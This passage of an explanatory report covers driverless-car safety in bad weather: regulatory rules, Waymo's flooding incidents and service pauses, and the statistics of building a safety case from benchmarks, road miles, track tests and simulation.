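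The UN rules for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, put the responsibility on the driver, who is expected to be in control at all times. The rules state that such a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions.

### US federal rules

The United States voted for the UN rules but was still at an early stage of developing its own. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving on 10 March 2026. The notice, published on 31 July, mentions no requirement on weather or degraded sensors. A separate proposal, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, would create a voluntary national programme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles.

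For now, federal regulators act largely after something has gone wrong. Companies must report certain crashes. From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up on such reports had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. As with the Tesla crashes, these counts do not give a crash rate for bad weather.

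One proposal would exempt automated vehicles without manual controls from the federal rules on windscreen wipers and defogging. NHTSA expects no harm to safety, arguing that these systems exist to give a human driver a clear view. That is reasonable for the windscreen of a car with no driver, but cameras also need clean glass, and the exemption would let manufacturers decide how to keep it clear.

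### Robotaxis in floods and snow

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tightened its weather limits after one of its cars drove into floodwater. The empty car entered the water in San Antonio on 20 April 2026 and ended up in a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo also recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles. In May another car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta, and Waymo paused service there, in Nashville and in four Texas cities.

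Waymo says it monitors forecasts, official alerts and live conditions, and that its cars can handle heavy rain, though it may pause service when the rain is intense or flash floods are possible. This monitoring was not enough in the Atlanta incident, when Waymo said the car stopped in deep water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. A forecast covers a whole area and can miss a local downpour, so the car also has to recognise the danger itself.

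The problem returned in San Francisco on 18 November. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one Waymo car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled on a flooded road. The cars had stopped, but they were obstructing other traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that this happened after a software update meant to address flooding. Five days later, Waymo suspended service before the next storms arrived, which avoids the problem of where the cars should stop.

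These reports don't show whether perception or planning was at fault. A flooded street can look like an ordinary wet one, and even a sharp image may not show how deep the water is. Testing on noisy or snowy images would probably not have exposed this weakness.

Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions in late November, so its Denver service is not yet evidence that a driverless car can carry passengers safely through a snowstorm.

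### From a robustness score to a safety argument

Suppose a developer wants to know how many pedestrians its cars would kill in heavy snow. The calculation needs at least these five numbers, all invented here:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of driving time in heavy snow | 0.5% |
| Pedestrians in the car's path per hour of snow | 0.2 |
| Chance that the camera network misses one until it is too late to stop | 5% |
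| Chance that radar and lidar then miss her too | 10% |
| Chance that the collision is fatal | 10% |

Multiplying the last four gives 10⁻⁴ deaths per hour of driving in snow. Including the first gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of all driving. The European Commission's regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ as a possible target for all causes together, so this hazard alone would produce five times the target rate.

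A robustness benchmark provides none of these numbers. At best, it measures how often the network misses a pedestrian in a single image, and an average detection score does not measure even that. Suppose the network misses 30% of pedestrians per image in snow, and that ten misses in a row make a collision unavoidable. With the same benchmark result, the chance of ten misses in a row could be 0.0006%, if the misses are independent, or 30%, about 50,000 times higher, if the network misses the same pedestrians in every image.

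The developer also has to count the misses in the car's planned path separately, at the distances where braking still helps.

The failure rates for radar and lidar must come from the same snow conditions as the camera's. Multiplying the camera's failure rate in snow by the lidar's failure rate in clear weather would make the car look safer than it is.

An operating limit changes the first number in the table. If the developer excludes heavy snow and the car detects 90% of it in time, exposure falls by 90% and the estimate falls to 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. This assumes that the snow it fails to detect is no more dangerous than the rest, which may be too optimistic because a car that doesn't detect the snow is also unlikely to slow down.

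A robustness score can still contribute to a safety case by showing which of two networks performs better on the same images, or that a software update has made detection in fog worse. A very low score on real snowy images is a strong reason to exclude snow from the operating conditions. A high score is much weaker evidence for including it, because every other step in the calculation still needs support.

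### Why rare weather leaves little road evidence

The most direct way to measure safety is to drive and count accidents. If deaths occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

$$\lambda\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death.

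Waymo said in May 2026 that its cars had driven 170 million miles autonomously (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, 2026). At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, that is 8.5 million hours. If 0.1% of those hours were in dense fog, that would be 8,500 hours. Even with no deaths in that time, the data would rule out only death rates in fog above about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 3,500 times the target.

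That target may be too strict for fog, since people also drive less safely in it. If fog makes human driving ten times as dangerous, a target of 10⁻⁶ might be fair, but the fleet would still need about 350 times as much driving in fog. Suspending service in the worst weather is sensible, but the fleet then gathers even less evidence about driving in those conditions. A major software change also weakens the evidence, because a different system drove the earlier hours.

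Less serious events happen more often, so they are more informative. If once in every 100 hours of fog the car brakes hard because it detected a road user late, 8,500 hours would contain about 85 such events, enough to reveal a large change between software versions. The developer would still have to show how these events relate to deaths.

### What tracks and simulation add

On a test track, testers can stage hazards in bad weather, such as a pedestrian stepping out, instead of waiting for them to happen. In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested driver assistance on a closed course while spraying water onto the windscreen to imitate rain. Cars with automatic emergency braking hit a stationary vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and in 33% at 35 mph (56 km/h). With lane keeping switched on, the cars left their lane in 69% of runs. These figures apply to driver assistance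 of that time, not to today's robotaxis. The method also tests only the effect of water on the windscreen, not the spray or slippery road that come with real rain.

Track tests need far fewer hours than road tests because every run contains the dangerous situation. By the formula above, 300 runs without a failure show that the car fails in fewer than about 1% of such encounters. In the snow example, camera, radar and lidar together missed 0.5% of pedestrians, and supporting that figure would take 600 runs without a failure. The runs also have to vary, because 600 runs with the same dummy in the same coat provide little evidence about other pedestrians. The artificial weather must be realistic too, and Xia and colleagues' measurements showed that a rain facility can produce much less rain than its setting indicates.

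Simulation can vary the coat, the distance and the snowfall millions of times, but any error in the simulated weather affects every run, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that simulated fog can be much too easy. The European Commission's regulation therefore requires manufacturers to show that their simulations agree with physical tests, and they cannot use simulation to replace the track and road tests it prescribes.

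Both methods mostly test situations that somebody has thought to include. A flooded street that looks merely wet may be missing from the tests until a car drives into one. Sidley explains that the draft UN rules therefore require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and revise their list of hazards accordingly.
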